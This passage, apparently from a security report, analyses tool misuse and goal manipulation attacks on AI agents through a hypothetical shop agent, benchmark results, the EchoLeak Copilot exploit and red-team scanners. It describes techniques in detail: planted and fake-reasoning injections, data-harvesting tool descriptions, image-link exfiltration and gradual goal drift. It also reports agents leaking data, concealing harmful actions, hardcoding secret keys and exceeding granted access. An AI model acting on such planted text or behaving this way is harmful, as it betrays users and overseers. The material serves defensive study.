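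A permission check compares one call with one rule. The agent may look up orders, it may write notes and it may send email, so all eight tool calls pass. The leak is a relation between two of them. It happens when an email $e$ contains some data $d$ such that

$$\text{owner}(d) \neq \text{recipient}(e)$$

A check on the lookup can identify the owner of the data but not the recipient, because there isn't one yet. By the time a check on the email can identify the recipient, the address in the message is text the model wrote, with no record of whose it is.

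The shop's program could label each piece of data with its owner and keep the label attached as the data moves. This is difficult because the model rewrites what it reads, so the program can't reliably track an address through it. To be cautious, the program could assume that any email sent after a lookup may contain everything the agent has looked up. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from telling a friend who is expecting a gift when the parcel will arrive. The notes in step 4 cause another problem, because the agent might send the email a week later in a new session, when labels that lasted only for the first session are gone.

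Chen and colleagues include an attack in which each planted text looks harmless on its own. One adds a task to update the user's emergency contact, another adds a task to pay a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work through the to-do list. An agent that follows all three sends the user's money to the attacker. A filter that inspects each text separately would find little to flag.

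In tests on customer-records software, agents were most vulnerable to data theft and other attacks whose steps looked like normal work. They were much better at refusing requests to write something obviously forbidden.

### Success rates in simulated workplaces

Early tests of tool misuse simulated the tools. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases. According to *ActBench* (2026), a newer test suite, reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu detected to be plausible in real use, so nearly a third may have been products of the simulation.

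DTap simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, with working databases behind them, so a judge can check whether the agent moved money or sent out a file. DTap has 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 ordinary tasks. In 1,998 of the attack tasks, a third party plants text for an honest user's agent to find (indirect attacks), and in the other 1,878 the user is the attacker (direct attacks).

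Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker to write the attacks. The attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each attack until it worked on a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 running on OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents. They then replayed the same attacks against eight other combinations of model and framework. One attempt is one task with its fixed attack, and it succeeds only if the agent fully achieves the malicious goal.

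| Framework and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
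| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

These attacks had already worked on another agent, so their success rates are higher than a random attack would achieve. But nobody adapted the attacks to the agent under test, so a determined attacker might do better. The attack techniques clearly matter, because when the researchers simply asked the agents to carry out the malicious goals, almost all of them refused and the success rate was close to zero.

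The paper's commentary doesn't always match its numbers. It calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw did better against indirect attacks. It also reports a gap of over 20% between direct and indirect attacks for every framework except Google's, but in the table that gap ranges from 1.7 to 18 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model, which is useful to know because a team can often change one without the other. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%, while ordinary task completion fell by only two points. Part of the drop in attack success may come from the test, since the attacks were tuned on OpenAI's framework.

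Keeping OpenClaw and changing the model makes a bigger difference, from 28.9% to 59.6%. *ActBench* also found more variation between models than between frameworks. Attack success ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in one framework, and from 73.7% to 94.4% across six agent frameworks running one model. The model in the second comparison seems to have been easy to attack, which left the frameworks less room to make a difference. Still, it would be a mistake to choose a framework that resists attacks and ignore the model.

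The customer-service tasks are the closest match for the shop. Indirect attacks in those tasks succeeded 23.4% of the time against Claude Code and 75.1% against Google's agent. The paper also reports that email and messaging services were easier to attack through than payment, shopping and travel-booking ones. I would not rely on that finding to treat the shop's email tool as a bigger risk than its refund tool, because Google's agent did worst in the travel domain, where attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time.

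Attacks also succeeded more often through poisoned tool descriptions than through text planted in emails, documents and other content. The rates were 31.4% and 19.7% against Claude Code, and 63.4% and 26.7% against Google's agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents apply some scrutiny to outside content but treat tool descriptions as part of their own setup. However, a poisoned description works only if someone at the shop installs the tool, whereas any stranger can send the shop a PDF.

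### Unsafe acts under ordinary requests

An agent can also misuse a tool when nobody is attacking it. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with a real browser, file system, command line and messaging tool in an isolated environment. Its 356 tasks consist of 80 written by hand and variations of them generated with GPT-4o. Some tasks had a malicious user, some had an honest user and a malicious colleague or customer, and some had only an honest user.

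With an honest user and no attacker, the agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a codebase because that was the quickest way to make the program work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour on honest requests (85.7%) but one of the lowest on malicious ones (about 30%). Its training had apparently taught it to recognise malicious requests, which doesn't stop it from taking a dangerous shortcut to complete a legitimate one.

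The researchers designed each task to contain an easy but unsafe solution and counted only runs in which the agent got far enough to encounter it, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall unsafe rate, 49%, but it failed early in about 40% of runs. Its rate as a share of all runs is closer to 30%. A more capable agent would fail early less often and so encounter the unsafe solution more often.

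The 49% also includes unsafe attempts that failed. For o3-mini, a language model judged behaviour unsafe in 73% of the counted runs, while a program that checked the final state of the files and websites detected damage in 32%.

### Tools that ask for the whole conversation

A tool's description can influence what arguments an agent passes to the tool, as well as whether the agent chooses it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malicious tools that collect an agent's private context in *ContextLeak*. Such a tool can't normally read the conversation, so the attack works only if the agent chooses the tool and passes the conversation to it as an argument, and the tool's code then sends the conversation to the attacker.

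Earlier attacks concentrated on getting the agent to choose the tool. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model to write names and descriptions that achieve both steps. They scored each candidate as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent ignores the tool} \\ 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell & \text{if the agent chooses it} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the arguments match the private context word for word, and $\ell$ measures how close they are in length. Each has a maximum of 1, so a complete leak scores 2.

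Agents running Qwen3-8B, the model used in training, chose the malicious tool for 86% to 92% of simulated users, depending on the type of context the tool targeted. The same tool descriptions worked on GPT-5.1 for 67% to 85% of users. When the target was the user's request, agents that chose the tool passed the request to it almost word for word.

The researchers also trained against a different open model, then tried 100 malicious tools on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool 22 times. Sonnet 4.6 may be harder to fool, but it also had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in training had only three to five harmless ones. Jia and colleagues found elsewhere that the attack weakens as the number of competing tools grows. All of these rates assume that the victim has already installed the tool.

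Four detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. The detectors look for suspicious instructions, and these descriptions contain none. A malicious description might contain only the claim that the tool gives better results with the full conversation, which is true of many legitimate tools. At the shop, a sign of this attack would be an address-formatting tool that receives a customer's entire ticket.

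Retraining the agent's model to resist injected instructions gave mixed results. One method, StruQ, cut the malicious tool's selection rate from 43% to 8% when the attack targeted the user's request. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the retraining damaging the model's ability to use tools. Their figures weakly support that explanation, since correct tool choices fell only from 18% to 15%. But a model that picks the right tool less than a fifth of the time is a poor guide to how the defence would work in practice.

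### Unauthorised calls and altered arguments

*AgentSafeEvo* distinguishes unauthorised tool invocation, where the agent takes an action beyond the original task, from parameter manipulation, where it takes the requested action with a changed recipient, target, scope or permission. A list of approved tools for each type of ticket could block many unauthorised calls, but it would not stop the $145 kettle refund, because that ticket needs the refund tool.

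Wang and colleagues built 10,310 attack tasks across these and eleven other subtypes, then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B against each other, one to construct attacks and the other to complete tasks safely. Training reduced the defender's failure rate from 60.4% to 31.3% on MCP Security Bench, which covers attacks made through tool names, parameters and responses, and from 49.1% to 17.8% on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader test. These results combine different kinds of attack, so they don't show whether altered arguments are harder to defend against than unauthorised calls.

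The attacker also improved, with its success rate against the original model rising from 55.8% before the contest to 92.6% after it. The final attacker still beat the final defender 49.8% of the time. Against GPT-5, which was not part of the training, the attacker's success rate rose from 12.3% to 22.5%. A scan that replays a fixed set of attacks would have missed that increase.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest models in DTap, date from the first half of 2026. The 2.64% in Anthropic's browser test of the later Claude Fable 5.1 is far below anything in the DTap table, but the attacks and tasks were different, so progress may not explain the whole gap. Model rankings can also change with the test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement on which were safest, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical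 rankings).

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company says they relied on a sham job interview, a doctored piece of developer software and one of Binance's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

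The security executive Ori Segal argued that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). He seems right about the fake interview and the tampered download, which are old methods.

The remaining step counts as tool misuse if the hackers fed the AI tool text that led it to use its access for them, but not if they took over an employee's account and gave the tool ordinary commands. In the second case, they didn't need to trick the model, and a conventional administration program with the same access might have worked just as well. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance dealt with access by rebuilding systems and retiring credentials linked to the affected engineers.

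### Is tool misuse just bad access control?

A security engineer might say that tool misuse is an old problem, in which a program does something harmful that it had permission to do, and that the fix is to remove the permission.

That is correct for much of the harm in this section. The six-address leak would end at step 3 if the shop's lookup tool returned only orders belonging to the customer who opened the ticket, or at step 5 if the email tool could write only to the address on the order. A running total would stop the $500 refund in three parts. Some published examples are even easier to fix, because few support agents need the powers involved. For instance, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests testing whether an agent will make a user an administrator, disable a firewall or hand over cloud credentials.

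*ActBench* applies this idea by defining a safe agent as one that stays within the permissions and changes that the harmless version of its task requires. However, the harmless version sometimes requires the same tool call that the attacker wants.

In the kettle example, a customer writes that the kettle arrived broken and attaches a photo. The order is his, the amount is $45, the return period is still open and the money would go back to his own card. Every permission rule the shop could write would allow this refund, which is correct if the kettle is broken but theft if the photo is fake. The shop can tell the two cases apart only by judging the evidence, and it has given that job to the agent.

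In a similar test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, models approved large discounts for persuasive customers who weren't entitled to them. A lower discount limit would have reduced the loss but would not have made the agent better at deciding who qualified for a discount. In another of their tasks, several models made a private code repository public at a fired employee's request. Checking the employee's access first would have prevented this.

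In ContextLeak, blocking the malicious tool from reading files doesn't help, because the agent sends it the conversation. The shop could refuse to install unvetted tools, which would help a great deal. It could also check every argument for private information, but Jia and colleagues point out that legitimate tools often need such information too. A delivery tool, for example, needs the customer's address.

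The shop can still limit how much a wrong judgement costs. It could require the customer to send the kettle back, or have a person approve refunds for anyone who has already had two that month. Human clerks fall for fake photos too, but a clerk who gets fooled may be more suspicious the next time, while a trick that works on the agent may keep working on every ticket until someone at the shop notices.

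## How goal manipulation attacks work and how often they succeed

An agent's model infers its objective from the whole context, which it rereads on every pass. The agent's program doesn't usually keep the objective in a protected place, so an attacker who can add text to the context can replace the task, add a second one, shift the objective over many turns, or leave the task alone and change the rules for doing it. Measured success rates range from zero to above 90%, and a model that resists one of these attacks can be vulnerable to another.

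### Where the working objective comes from

Four kinds of text shape the objective of the shop's agent. The shop's instructions give it the standing purpose of helping customers within the returns policy, and the ticket gives it the current task. The model uses both to write a plan, such as checking the order before deciding on a refund, and the plan stays in the context and guides later steps. The agent can't simply ignore attachments and tool results, because they can give it good reason to change the plan. For example, if the order lookup shows that the customer has already been refunded, the agent shouldn't issue another refund.

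An attacker who controls only one of these sources can imitate the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, describes fake system instructions as one of the most common techniques. Some attackers added an exception to one rule, while others wrote a full replacement for the developer's instructions. Attackers can also use fake user messages to alter or replace the user's request.

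Attackers can also imitate the agent's plan. Some competitors wrote text that resembled the model's own reasoning, so that the model seemed to have already considered and approved the request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranked 27 attack strategies from a later Gray Swan competition, and fake reasoning came first. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly ahead of the runner-up at 4.1%, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

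### Replacing the task

For example, an honest customer forwards a fake delivery notice and asks about a parcel. Hidden text in the notice describes a different job, and the model treats that text as a newer or more authoritative instruction. The model makes a new plan for that job, and the agent loop runs until the job is done, without answering the customer's question.

The best clue that an attack has replaced an agent's goal is that the agent neglects its original task. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) gave a spam filter small extra instructions, such as answering in JSON, and checked whether the model still followed them during an attack. Without an attack, Gemma-3-27B used JSON every time. Under six attacks that tried to replace its task, it did so 24% to 49% of the time.

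A hijacked agent can still look competent because it has the same model and tools as before. It finds the right records, fills in arguments correctly and recovers from errors, but it does so in pursuit of the wrong goal. A manager who monitors failed tool calls or the number of closed tickets would see nothing unusual. Only the customer would notice, and he might assume the shop's support is bad.

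### Adding a second task

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will let the agent complete its original task. For example, a customer service agent might tell a customer where their parcel is while also emailing other customers' addresses to a stranger. The customer sees only a correct answer, although the log contains a few extra tool calls among the ordinary ones.

The hard part is getting the agent to accept the extra job, because agents tend to reject a blunt order that has nothing to do with their task. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for attacks that unfold over many steps, gets around this by adding a step that connects the user's task to the attacker's. In one example, the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. The attacker first plants a reason to search the mailbox, which is plausible when arranging a meeting.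 The search then gives the agent a reason to send something. Each step follows from the last, even though the email is unrelated to the user's request.

In most of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and wrote a final reply that gave no sign of it. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, then summarizes the other emails without mentioning it. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the reply.

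Under this double requirement, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the second requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus took the harmful action far less often, and when it did, its reply met the requirement only about a quarter of the time. The 16% figure matters more to the shop because an unwanted refund costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

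### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of an added task in a widely used product is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that OWASP's volunteers have labeled in several ways. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found the weakness in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. They published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the weakness, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

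One of the discoverers, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the attack roughly as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee from outside the company. The instructions in the message read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets them through.
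2. The message is long and covers many office topics, such as onboarding and leave. This raises the chance that Copilot will retrieve part of it when the employee asks about something ordinary.
3. The employee asks such a question. Copilot puts the outside email into the same context as internal documents.
4. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally strips outside links and images from its replies, but the filter missed one way of writing them.
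5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. A security rule limits it to approved sites, but one of those, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. The request delivers the data to the attacker.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer would not have listed it as a source. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they did need to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

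Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and the documents it had retrieved. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in a Spanish government database of software flaws, gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. However, Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that Aim knew of none. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack could work in a real product, but it isn't evidence of how often criminals attempt one.

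*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes the attack as a chain of steps, each defeating a different safeguard. Most of those safeguards were unrelated to the model's objective. Removing every external link and image would have blocked this route for sending data out, but the model would have been just as easy to redirect. In 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another chain of flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that it could have let an attacker steal emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

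### Success rates from AgentDojo to the public competitions

Many later experiments build on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. Each test case pairs an ordinary request with a malicious one that the tester plants where outside text would normally appear, such as an email body. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as if a user had asked for it, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

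A hijack counts as a success whether or not the agent also finishes the user's task, so the attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker's task replaced the user's task or was added to it. AgentDojo describes its attacks as relatively simple.

In January 2025, CAISI reported tests of an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest performers on AgentDojo. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The new attacks worked 81% of the time against the same model, so the first rate was low mostly because the attacks were old. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to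 know much about the deployment.

CAISI's five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but the individual rates varied widely. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The ransom task succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that a team should still prepare for it because the damage would be so great.

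Gray Swan's first agent competition, in March and April 2025, was much larger. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' breakdown by category gives an overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

The category closest to goal manipulation was "conflicting objectives", in which an agent adopts a harmful or unauthorised objective over its safety guidelines. Attacks in this category succeeded 7.0% of the time, but all of them were direct, meaning the attacker typed to the agent. In the other three categories, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones, at 36.8% versus 4.2% for prohibited actions. The 7.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a planted document could change an agent's goals. In DTap's simulated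 workplaces, however, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones against seven of the eight agents.

Success rates by attempt and by goal can differ widely, as the follow-up competition shows. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which tool call they had to trigger, but each attack had only one turn to work.

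Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them against others. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A team that reuses attacks found on a weak model may therefore learn very little about a strong one.

Newer models do better on at least some of these tests. In the replay, 16% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026, so attackers have had several chances to adapt.

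Researchers have also started to report results in a way that suits a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), published in November, tests Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3 and other recent models with attacks that change in response to earlier failures. Its main measure is

$$\text{ARR@}k = \frac{\text{scenarios with no success in the first } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

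where ARR stands for attack resistance rate and $k$ can be as high as 150. Unlike an average over attempts, this can't look good merely because most attempts were poor. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and other outside defences, so the test measures the model rather than the finished product.

### Shifting the objective gradually

An attacker can also shift an agent's goal without ever giving it a new task. In AgentLAB's example, a user tells a shopping agent to favour cheaper products. The attacker plants text in product descriptions and search results that emphasises something else, such as a particular brand. The text would look normal in an advertisement. After reading enough of it, the agent starts comparing brands and buys the more expensive item.

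Every tool call in the log is appropriate for a shopping agent, and the purchase would be sensible for a user with different priorities. To detect the manipulation, an observer has to compare the purchase with the original instruction, which may be dozens of steps back.

Jiang and colleagues ran 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Language models planned the attacks and revised the planted text based on the agent's responses. Each attempt is one test case with a fixed maximum number of turns. The table covers the three kinds of attack closest to goal manipulation, plus a single blunt injection for comparison. The last column covers attacks in which a malicious user talks the agent into a task it would normally refuse.

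| Model | One blunt injection | Injection over several turns | Gradual drift | Persuasion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 27.2% |

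GPT-5.1 is the most instructive row. A team that tried only blunt injections would find it almost immune, but its objective drifted in nearly three-quarters of the tests designed to cause that. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite weakness. (The paper puts GPT-5.1's average over all five of its attack types at about 70%, but the five rates average 60%.)

The longer attacks had two advantages, more turns and the ability to adapt. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the rounds of rewriting separately on two models, and found that extra turns helped more.

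Long tasks may make agents more vulnerable to attack in another way. *WebTrap* (2026) gave web-browsing agents invented histories of various lengths in which they had followed either a right or a wrong path. The longer the history, the more likely the agent was to continue along its path, even a wrong one, but also to judge a correct path to be mistaken. WebTrap's attack uses both tendencies. It first draws the agent along a plausible path, then presents the attacker's goal when the agent is more likely to doubt its own course. The attack succeeded in 54.76% of short tasks and 71.43% of long ones.

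Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for single injections are hard to adapt to long attacks, but their figures for drift are more encouraging. Repeating the user's request at every round cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31.0%, and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results cut it to 7.8%. However, EchoLeak got past a similar classifier, so an attack written to evade this one would probably succeed more than 7.8% of the time.

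### Keeping the task and changing the rules

In reasoning hijacking, as Liu and colleagues define it, the agent keeps its original task but reaches a wrong decision because the attacker has supplied false criteria. The planted text contains no instruction to give a particular answer or take on a new task. For example, a spam email without links might include a claim that only messages with active links now count as spam, so the spam filter lets it through.

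The researchers automated this in four steps. One model lists the reasons it would give for labelling various emails as spam. A clustering program reduces the list to 20 typical reasons. The attacking model then finds reasons that don't apply to the spam email it is disguising, since even obvious spam lacks some of the usual signs. Finally, it adds a passage to the email in which it presents one or two of these reasons as the deciding rules, checks the email against them and wrongly concludes that it isn't spam.

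The method was tested on spam, toxic comments and negative reviews, and an attack succeeded if it reversed an answer that the model had originally got right. Without defences, it reversed 78% to 93% of the answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, depending on the task, and 94% to 96% of those from Gemma-3-27B. When the fake reasoning was removed, the rates for Gemma fell to between 46% and 58%.

StruQ and a similar retraining method, SecAlign, helped less against the false criteria than against ordinary injections. The false criteria still worked in 15% to 59% of cases, while attacks that tried to replace the task mostly stayed below 25%. The one large exception was an attack that gradually changes the subject, which succeeded 84.8% of the time on spam under SecAlign, compared with 55.3% for the false criteria.

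A model that has accepted false criteria looks more competent than any other hijacked agent. In the test with extra instructions, Gemma still answered in JSON 98% of the time under this attack. An observer would see the right task, the right format and a reasoned argument, so only someone who knew the correct answer could spot the problem. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and the company commits millions to the one it strongly recommends. The assistant favors that supplier because of a "summarize" button that the executive clicked on a blog weeks earlier and has forgotten.

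A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent wasn't manipulated. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steers an agent's reasoning through its memory, without changing the user's prompt. The stated aim is to make the agent take unintended actions on the way to a correct result. The attacker needs access to the agent's memory store, which a stranger sending a ticket to the shop wouldn't normally have.

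Whether false criteria count as goal manipulation depends on the definition. If the new spam rule were genuine, the filter would have been right to apply it, so by the check used earlier for the fake returns note, the filter's objective hasn't changed. Under OWASP's broader definition, false criteria do count. Liu and colleagues tested single classifications by fairly small open models, and they warn that the results may not carry over to agents that work in several steps. The shop would still have good reason to test for false criteria, because deciding whether a coffee machine qualifies for a refund is also a yes-or-no judgement.

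### Is this only prompt injection under another name?

Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products (Willison, 2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ravia also classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection, but wants more specific names within that class. He compares the class with buffer overflows, a family of software flaws. Giving one type, the stack overflow, its own name helped engineers develop a safeguard specifically for it.

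An engineer can stop the data leak in EchoLeak by removing any one of the three ingredients Willison describes, without having to decide whether Copilot's objective changed.

But prompt injection is a way into the agent, and it doesn't always change the agent's objective. The fake note about the coffee machine, for example, is an injection that leaves the objective alone. An objective can also change without an injection. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with ordinary requests and no attacker. In one case, a user asked for a guest to have weekly access through a smart lock, which the lock's software didn't support. The agent granted permanent access instead. A clumsy error might explain that, but it doesn't as easily explain the Replit agent that, by Sotiropoulos's account, invented its own maintenance task.

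The difference matters when the shop designs its tests. A test that plants instructions in PDFs and has a judge look for emails to strangers would catch an agent that took on a second task. It would miss a $180 refund approved under a false returns rule, because a refund is a normal response to that ticket and the judge would need to know the correct decision to spot the error. It would also miss a customer who shifts the agent's priorities over a long chat with no attachment, and any change of objective caused by ordinary tickets.

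The distinction between an attack's route and its effect also matters for some fixes. A filter on attachments blocks attacks that arrive in attachments, but not those that arrive through the chat. Repeating the customer's request at each step targets the effect. This more than halved GPT-5.1's drift, but it can't correct a false returns rule, because an agent following that rule is already doing what the customer asked.

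Microsoft (2025) separates measures that prevent injection, those that detect it and those that limit the damage. Limiting the damage often works regardless of the cause. Restricting the shop's email tool to the address on the order would stop a leak whether it came from a PDF, a persuasive customer or the agent's own mistake. Permissions can't settle a disputed refund, so the shop has to find out how the agent misapplied the returns policy. A reminder might be enough if the agent dropped the policy, but if it applied a false version, the shop has to check where that version came from.

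## How a scan turns a category into attacks and a verdict

To test for "tool misuse", a scanner has to turn the label into specific attack goals, such as getting the undeserved $180 refund at the invented shop, and run attacks that aim at them. If an attack fails, the scanner may revise it and try again. A judge then compares the record with a written criterion, such as whether the agent refunded that order, and the verdict counts toward the "tool misuse" score. Two products that use the same label can therefore differ in their goals, attacks, retries, criteria and scoring.

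### One label, different tests

The table compares how five products handle the two categories. It draws on Promptfoo's guide to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, Palo Alto Networks' *Start a Scan* (for its Prisma AIRS scanner), Dreadnode's *Agentic Red Teaming Overview*, and documentation from Microsoft and Strands Agents. These sources describe what the products do but don't show how well they work.

| Product | Closest match to tool misuse | Closest match to goal manipulation |
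|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | ASI02, with tests named excessive agency, MCP and tool discovery | ASI01, with tests named hijacking, system prompt override, indirect prompt injection and intent |
| Prisma AIRS | Tool misuse, with a separate category for tool chaining | Goal manipulation: objectives that depart from the intended behaviour or instructions |
| Microsoft | Prohibited actions: breaking a list of rules that the user approves | Task adherence: missing the user's goal, or breaking rules or procedures on the way |
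| Strands Agents | Excessive agency and business rule violation | Prompt injection: ignoring instructions or adopting a forbidden persona |
| Dreadnode | ASI02, judged by which tool ran and with what arguments | ASI01, with injections through the user, a tool's output or another agent |

Promptfoo builds its tests from plugins. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, there are 157, each a trained model that writes attacks on one kind of weakness. A user who selects an OWASP category gets a preset bundle of plugins.

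The bundle for tool misuse includes the excessive agency plugin, which seems out of place because it tests for false claims. Promptfoo's *Excessive Agency Plugin* explains that the plugin asks for things a text-only model can't do, such as sending an email or making a phone call, and checks whether the model claims to have done them. The shop's agent can send email, so its claim might be true, and a model that passed could still pay undeserved refunds. Promptfoo's description of ASI02 covers altered arguments, harmful chains of calls and permitted actions on a harmful scale, so the bundle's other two plugins would have to test for all of those.

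Promptfoo's bundles also overlap. The indirect prompt injection plugin runs under four of the ten categories: goal hijack, supply chain, memory poisoning and communication between agents. If the shop's agent follows hidden instructions, the scan report could show four failing categories because of one weakness.

Palo Alto Networks defines tool misuse as exploiting an agent's tools to perform unauthorised actions or reach resources beyond its authorised scope. OWASP's T2 covers only misuse within the agent's permissions, so the two definitions barely overlap. The $180 refund is clearly T2, but it fits Palo Alto's definition only if "unauthorised" includes breaking the shop's returns policy. The leak of six addresses would probably count as tool chaining, which Prisma AIRS reports separately.

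Prisma AIRS allows at most ten goals per scan, including any the user adds, and spreads them over the categories the user selects. If the user selects five categories, tool misuse might get two attack goals. The scanner writes better-targeted goals if it first profiles the agent, a step the user can skip.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't use the labels "tool misuse" or "goal manipulation". For its "prohibited actions" category, it generates a list of forbidden and restricted actions for the agent, which the user reviews and edits. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* explains that the scanner uses the approved list both to write the attacks and to judge them. If the user leaves an action off the list, the scan probably won't attack it or flag it.

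An entry that is too strict causes false alarms. Microsoft's sample list includes financial transactions among the high-risk actions that a person must confirm. The shop lets its agent refund up to $200 without approval, so unless the team edits the list, a legitimate $45 refund for a broken kettle could count as a violation. The scanner may not be able to test refunds, because its documentation lists calls to custom functions as unsupported.

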